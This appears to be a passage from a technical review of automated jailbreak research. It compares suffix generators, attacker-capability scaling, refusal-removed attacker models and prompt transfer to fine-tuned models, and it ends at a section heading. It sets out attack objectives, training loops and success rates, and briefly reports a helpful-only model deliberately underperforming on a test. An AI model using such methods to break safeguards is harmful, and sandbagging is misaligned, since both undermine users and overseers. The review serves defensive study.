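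Repeated tries alone don't explain the suffixes' success. When the researchers sent each plain AdvBench request to Vicuna-7B 100 times, 6.7% of the requests succeeded at least once, compared with 97% with suffixes. On MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, plain requests did slightly better than suffixed ones on a single try (27% against 25%), but after 100 tries they reached only 43%, against 100% with suffixes. The suffixes seem to help mainly by making each try different.

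Repetition may also explain much of the success of more elaborate attacks. PAIR has a language model rewrite a harmful request and then improve the rewrite based on the target's answers. Beetham and colleagues ran it against GPT-3.5 with 30 starting prompts and three rounds of improvement, and it succeeded on 98.8% of the requests. With 90 separate prompts and no rounds of improvement, it still succeeded on 92.7%.

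### How close sampling comes to an optimal attacker

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work, treats the attack as alignment in reverse. Let $\rho_0$ be the untrained generator, and let $R(x,q)$ be high when the suffix $q$ makes the target likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The attacker wants a generator that earns a high average reward but stays close to $\rho_0$, so that the suffixes remain natural. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same kind of objective, so the solution has the form derived earlier, $\rho_0$ reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ again sets the penalty for moving away from $\rho_0$. Sampling from that solution directly would require scoring every possible suffix. The attacker can approximate it with less computation through best-of-$N$ sampling, which means drawing $N$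 suffixes from $\rho_0$ and keeping the one with the highest reward. In the experiments, the researchers skipped the reward and tried all $N$ suffixes on the target.

Their theorem compares best-of-$N$ with $\rho^*$, a generator that always writes the most effective suffix:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_0)}{N-1}.$$

The numerator is large if GPT-2 would rarely generate the best suffix, but it doesn't depend on $N$, so the gap shrinks towards zero as the attacker draws more samples.

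The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it concerns a suffix's rank among those GPT-2 writes, not its success rate or reward. The proof replaces the reward with $\log F(R)$, where $F(R)$ is the share of the untrained generator's own suffixes that score lower. Ignoring ties, the rank $F$ of a random suffix is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the best of $N$ has an average $\log F$ of $-1/N$. The best possible value is 0, so the gap is $1/N$ regardless of the KL divergence. The best of 100 suffixes will typically lie in the top 1% of GPT-2's output. If nearly all of that top 1% fails against a target, as it does on most requests to Llama-2, the attack fails even though the theorem holds.

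### Does the generator's ancestry matter?

LIAR's results also allow a direct comparison between base and aligned models as generators of adversarial prompts. Beetham and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with larger generators, again without training them, and used each to attack Vicuna-7B. One of these generators was the Llama-2-7B base model, from which that version of Vicuna was fine-tuned.

| Generator | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
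|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (base, unrelated) | 12.6% | 53.1% | 97.1% |
| Llama-2-7B (base, the target's parent) | 11.6% | 54.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3-8B (base, a later Llama) | 10.4% | 46.9% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2-7B chat (aligned) | 32.9% | 40.3% | 41.4% |
| Vicuna-7B (the target itself) | 26.7% | 56.7% | 65.4% |

The parent did no better than GPT-2, although it has more than fifty times as many parameters and the target was fine-tuned from it. Shared pretraining apparently gives little or no advantage to a generator that hasn't been trained to write adversarial prompts, at least against this one target.

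Alignment mattered more. The aligned Llama-2 did nearly three times as well as its base version on a single try, but by the tenth try it was succeeding on almost no new requests. The researchers attribute this kind of plateau to less varied output. Its strong start is harder to explain, but the scoring method may have contributed. The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and an aligned model may write suffixes that make the request harmless, so that the target answers it without refusing. The paper doesn't rescore these answers with a stricter judge, so the 32.9% may overstate the aligned model's skill.

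### Safety-Net: how much protection does tuning add?

Beetham and colleagues use the same framework to define Safety-Net, a measure of the distance that safety tuning puts between a model and harmful behaviour. Imagine training a base model on a reward for unsafe answers, and call the result $\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$. Now imagine first aligning the base model on a safety reward and only then training it on the unsafe reward. Call that $\pi_{\text{algo}}$; it stands for the aligned model under attack. The safety net is the difference in their average unsafe reward:

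$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}}\big[R_{\text{unsafe}}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{algo}}}\big[R_{\text{unsafe}}\big].$$

In the earlier example with two possible answers, the base model complied with a harmful request 80% of the time, and alignment with rewards of $+1$ for refusing and $-1$ for complying, at $\beta = 0.5$, cut this to 6.8%. An attacker who starts from the base model and uses the opposite rewards with the same $\beta$ reaches 99.5% compliance and an average unsafe reward of 0.99. If the attacker starts from the aligned model instead, the attacker's factors exactly cancel the developer's in this idealised setting. This restores the base model, with 80% compliance and an average unsafe reward of 0.60. The safety net is the difference between the two averages, 0.39.

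The paper proves an upper limit on the safety net:

$$\Delta(x) \le \max_y\big(R_{\text{unsafe}}-R_{\text{safe}}\big) - \min_y\big(R_{\text{unsafe}}-R_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

In the example the limit is 4, which is uninformative because averages of rewards between $-1$ and $1$ cannot differ by more than 2. Whenever the two rewards are exact opposites, the limit is twice the largest possible gap between any two models. An upper limit also can't guarantee protection, because it is only a maximum for the margin of safety, which could still be zero.

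The researchers made a rough estimate of this limit. For each request, they took ten GPT-2 suffixes and calculated the target's perplexity on the opening "Sure," after each one. Perplexity rises as text becomes less probable to a model. The difference between the highest and lowest of the ten values is the Safety-Net score. Llama-2-7B chat scored highest, at 253, and Falcon-7B lowest, at 211. Five of the six models rank in the same order by this score as by their resistance to three other attacks. The exception, Pythia, has the third-highest score, although those attacks broke it most often. The calculation doesn't use the base version of any target, so it can't separate the protection added by safety tuning from other sources of resistance.

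### AdvPrompter: finding suffixes and learning from them

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) had already noticed in *AdvPrompter* that a Llama-2-7B base model, without further training, jailbreaks Vicuna-7B more often when it generates more suffixes. They trained the model to make each suffix more likely to succeed.

Their loss for a suffix $q$ has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y) = -\sum_t \gamma_t \log p_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid x,q,y_{1:t-1}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \log p_{\text{base}}(q_i\mid x,q_{1:i-1}).$$

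The first part is GCG's objective for an agreeable opening $y$, except that the weights $\gamma_t$ put the most emphasis on the opening's first tokens. The second part keeps the suffixes readable by penalising those to which the base model assigns low probability. The generator is also initialised from this base model.

They could not train the generator directly with the gradient of this loss, because a suffix is a string of separate tokens and the gradient doesn't pass cleanly through the choice of each one. They also tried reinforcement learning, which had worked for Perez and colleagues, but it did not improve the success rate. They say the likely reasons include the 32,000 possible tokens at each step and the rarity of successful suffixes.

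AdvPrompter alternates between two steps instead. In the search step, the generator stays fixed and proposes several possible next tokens for a suffix. The algorithm scores each proposal by the loss, keeps the most promising partial suffixes and extends them, until it has a complete suffix for each training request. In the training step, the researchers fine-tune the generator's weights $\theta$ to make those suffixes more probable:

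$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} -\log p_\theta\big(q(x,y)\mid x\big).$$

As the generator improves, it proposes better tokens, so the next search finds better suffixes to train it on. The algorithm also stores the best suffixes and gives priority to those that broke the target. Early in training, the search finds worse suffixes than AutoDAN, a slower method that uses the target's gradients, but later it matches or beats AutoDAN. The search doesn't need the target's gradients, but it does need the target's token probabilities for a response opening that the attacker chooses, which most chat services don't reveal.

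The generator started from the Llama-2-7B base model, and one of the targets, Llama-2-7B chat, is the aligned version of exactly those weights. That makes it the closest of these experiments to an attack that turns a base model against its own descendant. It was also the least successful:

| Target | Relation to the generator's starting weights | 1 try | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | Aligned version by the same developer | 1.0% | 7.7% |
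| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tune by other developers | 33.4% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Unrelated | 54.3% | 96.1% |
| Falcon-7B Instruct | Unrelated | 78.8% | 98.1% |
| Pythia-12B chat | Unrelated | 80.3% | 100% |

These are success rates on 104 requests that the generator had not seen in training. When the researchers first trained the generator on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B, its success rate on Llama-2 chat over ten tries rose to 46.1%. Even with that gain, sharing a base model with the target gave no visible advantage. There may have been an advantage that these results don't show, because Meta had put far more work into Llama-2's refusals than went into the other models', and the researchers used the same starting weights throughout. Isolating the effect of a shared base model would require attacking one target with generators trained from several base models.

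Paulus and colleagues counted these answers as successes if they contained no refusal phrases. They also rescored some with StrongREJECT, which grades each answer between 0 and 1. On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter's score fell from 87.5% to 72.8% with ten tries, and from 33.4% to 22.7% with one. According to the paper, the attacks rank in the same order under the stricter judge. This holds for ten tries but not for single tries on Mistral, where AdvPrompter leads when answers are checked for refusal phrases and GCG leads under StrongREJECT.

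To test whether the suffixes transfer to other models, the researchers trained a generator against Vicuna-13B and used its suffixes on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With one try, these suffixes succeeded more often than those from GCG and AutoDAN, and the lead was larger with ten tries.

The same generator can help a defender. Paulus and colleagues had it write 2,000 attack prompts and fine-tuned the target to refuse them. On Mistral-7B, the attack's success rate within six tries on requests held out from training fell from 93.3% to 1.9%, while a general knowledge score barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.1%. When they then trained the generator again on the fine-tuned model, its success rate recovered to only about a third of the original.

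### ADV-LLM: keeping what succeeds

*Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its starting point as a "pretrained LLM", but each generator began as a copy of the aligned model it was meant to attack, so that the two would share a vocabulary. This shows that an attacker doesn't need a base model. The method doesn't depend on the generator complying with a request to write an attack, because the algorithm uses it to predict tokens and then trains it on the attacks that worked.

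A model starting from scratch would have too few successes against a well-aligned target to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the search a short hand-written suffix to build on, and replaced GCG's standard opening with one closer to how the target usually begins a helpful answer. For Llama-3-8B, these two changes cut the average loss on the opening from 3.13 to 0.54 before any search. Much of the drop came from choosing an opening that was already more probable, so it doesn't directly measure any increase in harmful answers.

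The loop then runs for five rounds. The generator extends the starting suffix in many random ways for each request, and the algorithm keeps the versions that make the agreeable opening most probable. It tries the longer ones on the target and saves those that draw an answer without a refusal phrase. The researchers fine-tune the generator on all the suffixes saved so far and start the next round with less randomness, so the search gradually narrows to the kind of suffix that has worked. One round was often enough to break Vicuna, while the Llama models took more.

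Because the filter checks only for refusal phrases, some of the saved suffixes don't actually work, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The generator trains on those too. This is a milder form of the problem in "Explore, Establish, Exploit", where a generator learned to exploit its judge's mistakes.

Sun and colleagues report every result under three judges: a list of refusal phrases, Meta's Llama Guard 3, and GPT-4 instructed to accept only detailed and useful answers. With one try per request, the generator trained on Llama-3-8B jailbroke that model on 88%, 87% and 69% of requests, respectively. With 50 tries, the rate was at least 98% under all three judges.

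The judges disagreed much more about transfer. The following figures are for the same generator's suffixes on GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model from 2024:

| Judge | 1 try | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 67.1% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.4% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4, strict instructions | 9.8% | 48.7% |

The success rate of the same attack on the same model can range from 10% to 100%, depending on the judge and the number of tries. On GPT-3.5, the success rate with 50 tries was 99% even under the strictest judge.

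All these requests came from AdvBench, and the researchers had trained the generators on the full set of 520, so the results measure performance on requests the generators had already seen. On 100 unfamiliar requests from MaliciousInstruct, the success rate with a single try on Llama-3-8B, under the GPT-4 judge, was 24% instead of 69%. With 50 tries it was still 98%, so training on familiar requests mostly inflated the chance of succeeding on the first try.

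### Why the figures do not form a ranking

If any response without a refusal phrase counts as a success, ADV-LLM jailbroke Llama-2-7B chat on 82% of requests with one attempt, AdvPrompter on 1.0%, and LIAR on 0.65%. More training seems to help, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap comes from the training loops.

ADV-LLM started from a hand-written suffix and was tested on requests from its own training set, while AdvPrompter was tested on new ones. Both used the target's token probabilities during training, but LIAR has no access to these. The papers also differ in their lists of refusal phrases and in how much text the judge reads. Beetham and colleagues checked only about the first 30 tokens of each answer. When they let Vicuna-7B write 150 tokens, LIAR's success rate over 100 tries fell from 96% to 88%, because some answers began by agreeing and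 refused later.

The papers also differ in their use of system prompts. Sun and colleagues ran every target with its default system prompt, and found that two earlier attacks, whose developers had left it out, no longer worked on the Llama models. Beetham and colleagues saw a smaller effect with LIAR. Wrapping each prompt in a reminder to answer safely lowered LIAR's success rate over 100 tries from 97% to 60% on Vicuna-7B and from 80% to 33% on Vicuna-13B.

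### Tests on later models

The original target models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results on them are now mainly of historical interest. Beetham and colleagues later tested both LIAR and AdvPrompter on newer models, with 100 tries per request. For AdvPrompter, they reused a generator trained to attack Vicuna-7B instead of retraining it.

| Target | AdvPrompter | LIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 96% |
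| Qwen2-VL 72B | 59% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 37% |

Training on a much weaker, unrelated model clearly helped against GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, but not against Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3's high rates are odd, since the same GPT-2 suffixes broke only 18% of requests on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models may follow an awkward suffix more readily, or they may give more answers that contain neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4.1 several times, and none of the three methods' own papers covers a newer model.

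More recent work suggests that a suffix generator needn't be a language model with broad pretraining. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small network on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found against three open models. The network generates each suffix in a few hundredths of a second without reading the request, and the attacker tries several. When tested on other models, the suffixes succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% to GPT-4o, more than twice the rate of the best competing attack with the same number of tries. The comparison doesn't include AdvPrompter, ADV-LLM or LIAR.

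Using a model related to the target may matter more when the attacker searches with the model's gradients than when the model only writes the prompts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG on Qwen3-4B to find suffixes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In cases where the attack worked on Qwen3-4B, the suffixes also worked 24% to 30% of the time on the much larger Qwen3-235B. They mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family, where the highest success rate was 7.7%, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

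## Attackers with their refusals removed: a study of model pairs

A generator may jailbreak a related target because the two share ancestry, because it doesn't refuse to write attacks, or because it is a capable model. In the LIAR experiments, a base model attacked its own descendant no better than GPT-2, an unrelated and far smaller model. But LIAR's generators only had to continue a text. An attacker that has to plan, read the target's replies and try again may benefit more from being capable, and it also has more chances to refuse.

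Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested 22 attacker models in more than 600 pairings with target models. They first removed the refusals from all the attackers, because a capable model that declined the task would otherwise have looked like a weak attacker.

### How aligned models behave as attackers

Refusals can make a large model nearly useless as an attacker. In *ATTCK-R*, a study from October, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) asked aligned models to lead a target step by step into breaking its rules. Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attack prompts for only 16%, 21% and 17% of 100 harmful goals against three different targets, although the instructions presented the task as red teaming. Most of the attacks it completed were weak. Of the models the researchers tried, only Alibaba's Qwen-3 family complied across the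 full range of goals, so every attacker in their main experiments is a Qwen-3 model. They did not measure how much an attacker's refusals lower its success rate, and leave that to future work.

*Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams, 2026) offers indirect evidence on that. The study used the same eleven models as attackers and targets in about 6,000 conversations of up to five turns, and three judge models scored the harm from 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B refused to attack 59% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B 0.3%. Attackers that refused more often drew out less harm (a correlation of −0.927), though part of this may be automatic, since an attacker's refusal ended the conversation. Refusal wasn't the only factor, because harm still rose with the attacker's size relative to the target's (a correlation of 0.51) when the researchers excluded the refused conversations.

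Some aligned models readily attack other models. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes an experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues in which four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) jailbroke other models with an overall success rate of 97.14%. Gemini and Grok are closed models, so their refusals were presumably intact. Whether an aligned model makes a poor attacker therefore depends on the model and probably on how the instructions describe the task. This variation is a good reason to remove refusals before comparing attackers on anything else.

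### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues took their attackers from five model families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The 29 targets included the original, aligned versions of these models and closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All targets ran with the same safety-focused system prompt.

The researchers used PAIR and three other methods in which a language model writes the attack in ordinary prose. TAP explores several rewrites of a request at once and keeps the best, PAP draws on a list of persuasion techniques, and Crescendo spreads the request over several turns. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and a request counted as broken if any attempt worked. For each pair of models, the researchers kept the success rate of the most successful method, so their figures are close to a worst case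 for the target.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. If $c$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(c_{\text{attacker}}) - \operatorname{logit}(c_{\text{target}}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and positive when the attacker's is higher. The researchers preferred this to subtracting the scores because subtraction treats a rise from 89% to 99% the same as a rise from 20% to 30%, even though the first removes nearly all of a model's remaining errors and the second removes few. A simple ratio of the scores, on a log scale, fitted the data marginally better, but they kept the logit because they expect it to work better as models approach perfect scores.

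For each target they fitted a line to the results of all its attackers:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b.$$

The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. The median values across targets were $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, excluding the Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B because the line fitted them poorly. For a target that scores 40% on the exam, the median curve predicts that an attacker scoring 20% will succeed on 8% of the requests, one scoring 40% on 31%, and one scoring 60% on 65%. An equally capable attacker therefore fails on more than two-thirds of requests on the median curve, although the paper describes an attacker as highly effective while its capability matches or exceeds the target's.

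An attacker's average success rate across all targets rose almost linearly with its exam score. The rank correlation was above 0.84 (the paper's introduction gives 0.88). The pattern also held on ClearHarm, a second set of requests, where PAIR succeeded more often overall.

More capable targets were generally harder to break, but the three Llama 2 chat models and Llama-3-8B resisted even much stronger attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the Llama 2 models to refuse too readily, sometimes rejecting even harmless requests, and trained Llama-3-8B on attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Thus, an exam score is a poor measure of a target's defences when the developer has put unusual effort into safety.

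The curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets predicted the success rates well on closed reasoning models, which the fit had not used. But all of those models were more capable than every attacker, so this tested only the lower end of the curve.

The researchers also used the median curve to forecast how well human testers will do. They assigned a human expert an exam score of 89.8% and predicted that human attacks will succeed less and less often as models surpass that level. The forecast assumes that an exam score represents a person's skill at deception and that attack methods won't change, but the researchers found that stronger methods work across wider capability gaps. In *ATTCK-R*, Qwen-3 attackers with at most 32 billion parameters broke OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.5 on about 60% of goals, despite a safety prompt. The attack and the judge differ from those in the earlier study, so this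 result doesn't refute the curve, but it suggests that weak attackers will remain useful for longer than the forecast implies.

### Which abilities predict a good attacker

Exam scores in psychology, health, philosophy and other fields that the paper groups as social sciences predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasion, as human con artists do. The evidence for this is thin. Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, so every correlation was high, and multiple-choice questions about psychology don't measure the ability to persuade.

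In the main experiments, each attacker also graded the target's replies during the attack. The researchers then ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and varied only the judge. More capable judges agreed better with HarmBench's own classifier and were better at choosing the single most promising prompt. But the share of requests broken within 25 attempts hardly changed, because better grading did not lead the attacker to write better prompts. A separate classifier identified the successes among the 25 attempts, which a real attacker would still need some way to do.

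Training can also make a model a much better attacker without making it more knowledgeable. The survey describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. *Red-TTT* (2026) keeps training the attacker during the attack, updating its weights after each round of attempts on a request. With 120 attempts per request, this method had an average success rate of 72.4%, compared with 55.9% when all the attempts came from an unchanged attacker. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their exam-based measure would miss such gains, but point out that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

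### Base, helpful-only and refusal-removed models

Three kinds of model can write attacks without the refusals of an ordinary chat model, and they reach that state by different routes.

| | Base model | Helpful-only model | Model with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining only | Training to follow instructions, but not to refuse | Full safety alignment, which somebody then undid |
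| Following instructions | Unreliable without examples or further training | Good | Usually good, but sometimes worse than before |
| Refusals | None trained in, though some can appear after instruction tuning | Few in most models, frequent in some | Few, though some can remain |
| Who has it | Often anyone | Mostly the developer | Anyone who can modify an open model |

LIAR showed that a base model can generate suffixes. But a base model can't reliably carry out an attack like PAIR, which requires it to follow long instructions and respond to feedback. The results of Panfilov and colleagues therefore don't extend to base models without further tuning.

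In practice the names overlap. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) describes helpful-only models as widely used internal tools at leading AI companies, and OpenAI has built an attacker from one. Outside researchers had no such models, so Zhao and Dong released Jinx, a series made from popular open-weight models. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the research organisation FAR.AI also uses "helpful-only" for chat models whose refusals it has removed.

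*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures what a model could do for someone who removes its safeguards. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after removal. If removal raises a model's compliance from 5% to 95% and leaves its accuracy at 80%, its effective dangerous capability rises from 0.04 to 0.76, a gap of 0.72. With an accuracy of 55%, the same change in compliance gives a gap of about 0.50.

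The Llama-3 models behaved much like this. Most of the originals complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the altered versions complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest and barely changed when refusals were removed, so the gap between the two versions grew with size. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied with dangerous requests much more often than the others even before removal. The same model refused most of the attack-writing tasks in *ATTCK-R*, so how often a model answers harmful requests is apparently a poor guide to how often it will agree to attack another model.

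These results support an assumption behind the study of model pairs, that removing refusals leaves a model's knowledge intact. But the multiple-choice exam scores may overstate how capable some attackers still were. One of the toolkit's two removal methods lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a drop that did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. Similarly, the MMLU-Pro scores of Panfilov and colleagues' attackers moved by at most four points, but their scores on a test of following instructions fell by up to 18. Some of these attackers also began to answer the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target, and the researchers had to correct this.

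Tuning a model never to refuse can have less obvious side effects. Researchers who examined several of these helpful-only models in 2026 found that Jinx's 32-billion-parameter version sometimes recommended dangerous or criminal acts in reply to ordinary questions. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and both models often expressed regret after complying. A helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test more often than the ordinary version when a high score would have interfered with its assigned goal. A tester whose attacker refuses or holds back could mistake the attacker's failures for strength in the target. Training models to have a consistent helpful-only character reduced several, but not all, of these problems, and some of the models trained this way deliberately underperformed even more often.

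The same work suggests that base models are not always free of refusals. The researchers tuned base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics. The models also learned to follow instructions on other subjects, but some of them often refused harmful requests, even though nobody had trained them to. A likely reason is that pretraining text now contains many conversations in which chatbots refuse such requests. An attacker who tunes a target's base model to write attack prompts may therefore still have to deal with refusals.

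### Separating ancestry from capability

The 600 pairings show that capability matters, but as published they can't show whether shared ancestry does. The study fits a separate line for each target, with the capability gap as the only explanatory variable. If related attackers did better than their exam scores predict, the difference would appear only as scatter around the line. Nathanson and colleagues' analysis has the same limitation, because it estimates separate effects for the attacker's family and the target's family but no effect for the two families being the same.

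Some evidence does suggest that relatedness between models helps. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained an attacker on conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker then broke that model on 88% of requests with one try. It also broke the larger Qwen2.5-72B on 64%, compared with 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. If only capability mattered, the larger Qwen should have been harder to break than the small Llama. But in this study the final target is related to the model the attacker practiced on, not to the attacker itself. Qwen2.5-72B may also have weaker safeguards, which one could check by attacking it with a model trained on conversations with Llama.

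A better test would cross attackers with targets. Let $A_a$ stand for the strength of attacker $a$, $T_t$ for the vulnerability of target $t$, and $R_{at}$ be 1 if the two come from the same base model and 0 otherwise. Then fit

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}_{at}) = A_a + T_t + \gamma R_{at}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the advantage of shared ancestry. For example, Llama-2-7B chat and Vicuna-7B come from the same base model, while Mistral-7B and the Qwen models are unrelated to it. One could attack Vicuna and Mistral with a refusal-free Llama-2 chat model and with a refusal-free Qwen model. In this model of the data,

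$$\gamma = (\text{Llama on Vicuna} - \text{Llama on Mistral}) - (\text{Qwen on Vicuna} - \text{Qwen on Mistral}),$$

where each term is the logit of a success rate. The attackers' strengths cancel, and so do the targets' weaknesses. If both attackers find Vicuna easier than Mistral by the same margin, ancestry adds nothing. If Llama's margin is larger, the shared base model may be the reason, perhaps because related models represent harmful requests in similar ways.

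Panfilov and colleagues already have results for pairs like these, so they could run this comparison without new attacks. With 50 requests per pair, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so they would need to pool many pairs to detect a modest effect. It would also help to count models as related only if they share a base model, since the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 have different weights despite the shared name.

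Even this would only compare attackers made from finished chat models. To measure how much it helps to attack with the target's own base model, a researcher would have to fine-tune that model and an equally capable, unrelated base model on the same attack-writing data, check that neither refuses, and test both on several targets, including models fine-tuned from each.

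## From a released model to its fine-tuned versions: Probe-Guided Projection

Tan and colleagues built GCG prompts on several parent models and tried each set on the fine-tuned versions of every parent, to separate the effect of ancestry from the strength of an attack. They then designed their own attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), which searches for prompts that are likely to still work after fine-tuning.

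In the paper's threat model, called "pretrain-to-finetune", the attacker has the parent model's weights and knows that the target was fine-tuned from that model, but can't query the target. An attacker who succeeds under these conditions could prepare an attack before the target exists and reuse it on other models with the same parent.

Tan and colleagues let the attacker query the target in the first version of the paper, from December 2025. They later removed that access, but the attack's reported success rose from 60.4% to 69.6% on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and from 51.2% to 75.8% on those of Llama-3-8B. The attack had evidently changed too, and some conclusions differ between the two versions.

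### Do GCG prompts survive fine-tuning?

All eight "pretrained" parents in the main experiments are chat models that their developers had already aligned with SFT and then reinforcement learning. They are Llama 2 chat 7B and 13B, Llama-3-8B Instruct, and 7B chat models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Baichuan2 families. The results therefore don't apply to base models, which have no trained refusals for the search to overcome.

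Tan and colleagues made the target models by fine-tuning each parent separately on five public datasets: two of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), two of programming tasks (CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol), and one of school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Training went through each dataset once and took about 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment used GCG to build prompts for 100 AdvBench requests on each parent, then tested them on the five fine-tuned versions of every parent. Across the parents tested, prompts transferred best to the versions fine-tuned from the model they were built on. Ancestry therefore affects how well GCG prompts transfer, at least when the target is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the parent.

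A later comparison suggests that shared weights matter more than a shared developer. The researchers tested suffixes that GCG had optimised on Llama-2-7B chat and Vicuna-7B together. On HarmBench requests, these suffixes had a TSR of 38.4% on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B chat, but only 1.2% on those of Llama-2-13B chat, which Meta had developed alongside the smaller model. The larger model is also harder to break when GCG attacks it directly (28%, against 47% for the smaller model), but that difference is much too small to explain the gap in TSR.

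Even so, light fine-tuning stopped many of the prompts from working. GCG jailbroke Llama-2-7B chat on 45% of AdvBench requests, and the average TSR on its fine-tuned versions was 24.4%, so about 54% of the successful prompts still worked on them. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 34% and 12.4%, so about 36% still worked.

### Predicting which prompts will transfer

Tan and colleagues suspected that the parent's internal activations already contain information about which prompts will survive. When a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes such a vector $h$ and calculates

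$$s = w^\top h + b.$$

If $s$ is positive, the probe predicts that the prompt will transfer. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate the two groups of prompts. Moving the hidden state in the direction of $w$ raises the score.

To train the probe, the attacker needs examples of prompts that do and don't transfer, but can't get them from the real target. The attacker therefore fine-tunes the parent on unrelated public data to produce surrogate models and tries the prompts on those. The attacker labels each prompt 1 if it also breaks the surrogate and 0 if it doesn't. The probe's only input is the parent's hidden state.

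The researchers then tested the probes on fine-tuned models whose labels were not used in training. For example, a probe trained on labels from the Dolly, CodeAlpaca and GSM8K versions of Llama 2 might be tested on predicting transfer to the Alpaca version. Accuracy was around 75% from the middle layers on, and lower in the early layers. Guessing would give 50%, because the test set contained equal numbers of both kinds of prompt.

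The probes in the December version scored higher, between 84% and 92% on the five fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, but they could have done so just by recognising failed attacks. Of 250 GCG prompts, 162 had failed on the parent and 175 failed on its Alpaca version. Since prompts that fail on a parent rarely work on its descendants, most of the "non-transferable" prompts had probably never worked on either model. In the revised version, the probe predicts transfer for prompts that already work on the parent, so its 75% accuracy is better evidence of a signal specific to transfer.

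The probe may simply be detecting how decisively a prompt overcomes the parent's refusals, rather than a separate property that makes prompts transferable. A prompt that only just overcomes them is more likely to fail after a small change to the weights than one that overcomes them easily. Comparing the probe's predictions with the probability that the parent assigns to a harmful answer would help to distinguish these explanations.

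A probe's accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well it guides an attack. On the last layer of Llama-2-7B, two nonlinear classifiers predicted transfer more accurately than the linear one (82.7% and 80.5%, against 77.4%). Yet attacks guided by them had TSRs of only 3% and 2% on the Alpaca version, against 69% with the linear probe. Tan and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear classifiers distort the geometry that the attack relies on. Alternatively, the search may have found inputs that the classifiers misjudged, as the generators did in "Explore, Establish, Exploit". The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers may not have rerun the nonlinear variants with the revised attack. Those variants' TSRs are identical in both versions of the paper, while the linear probe's rose from 59% to 69%.

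### Using the probe to guide an attack

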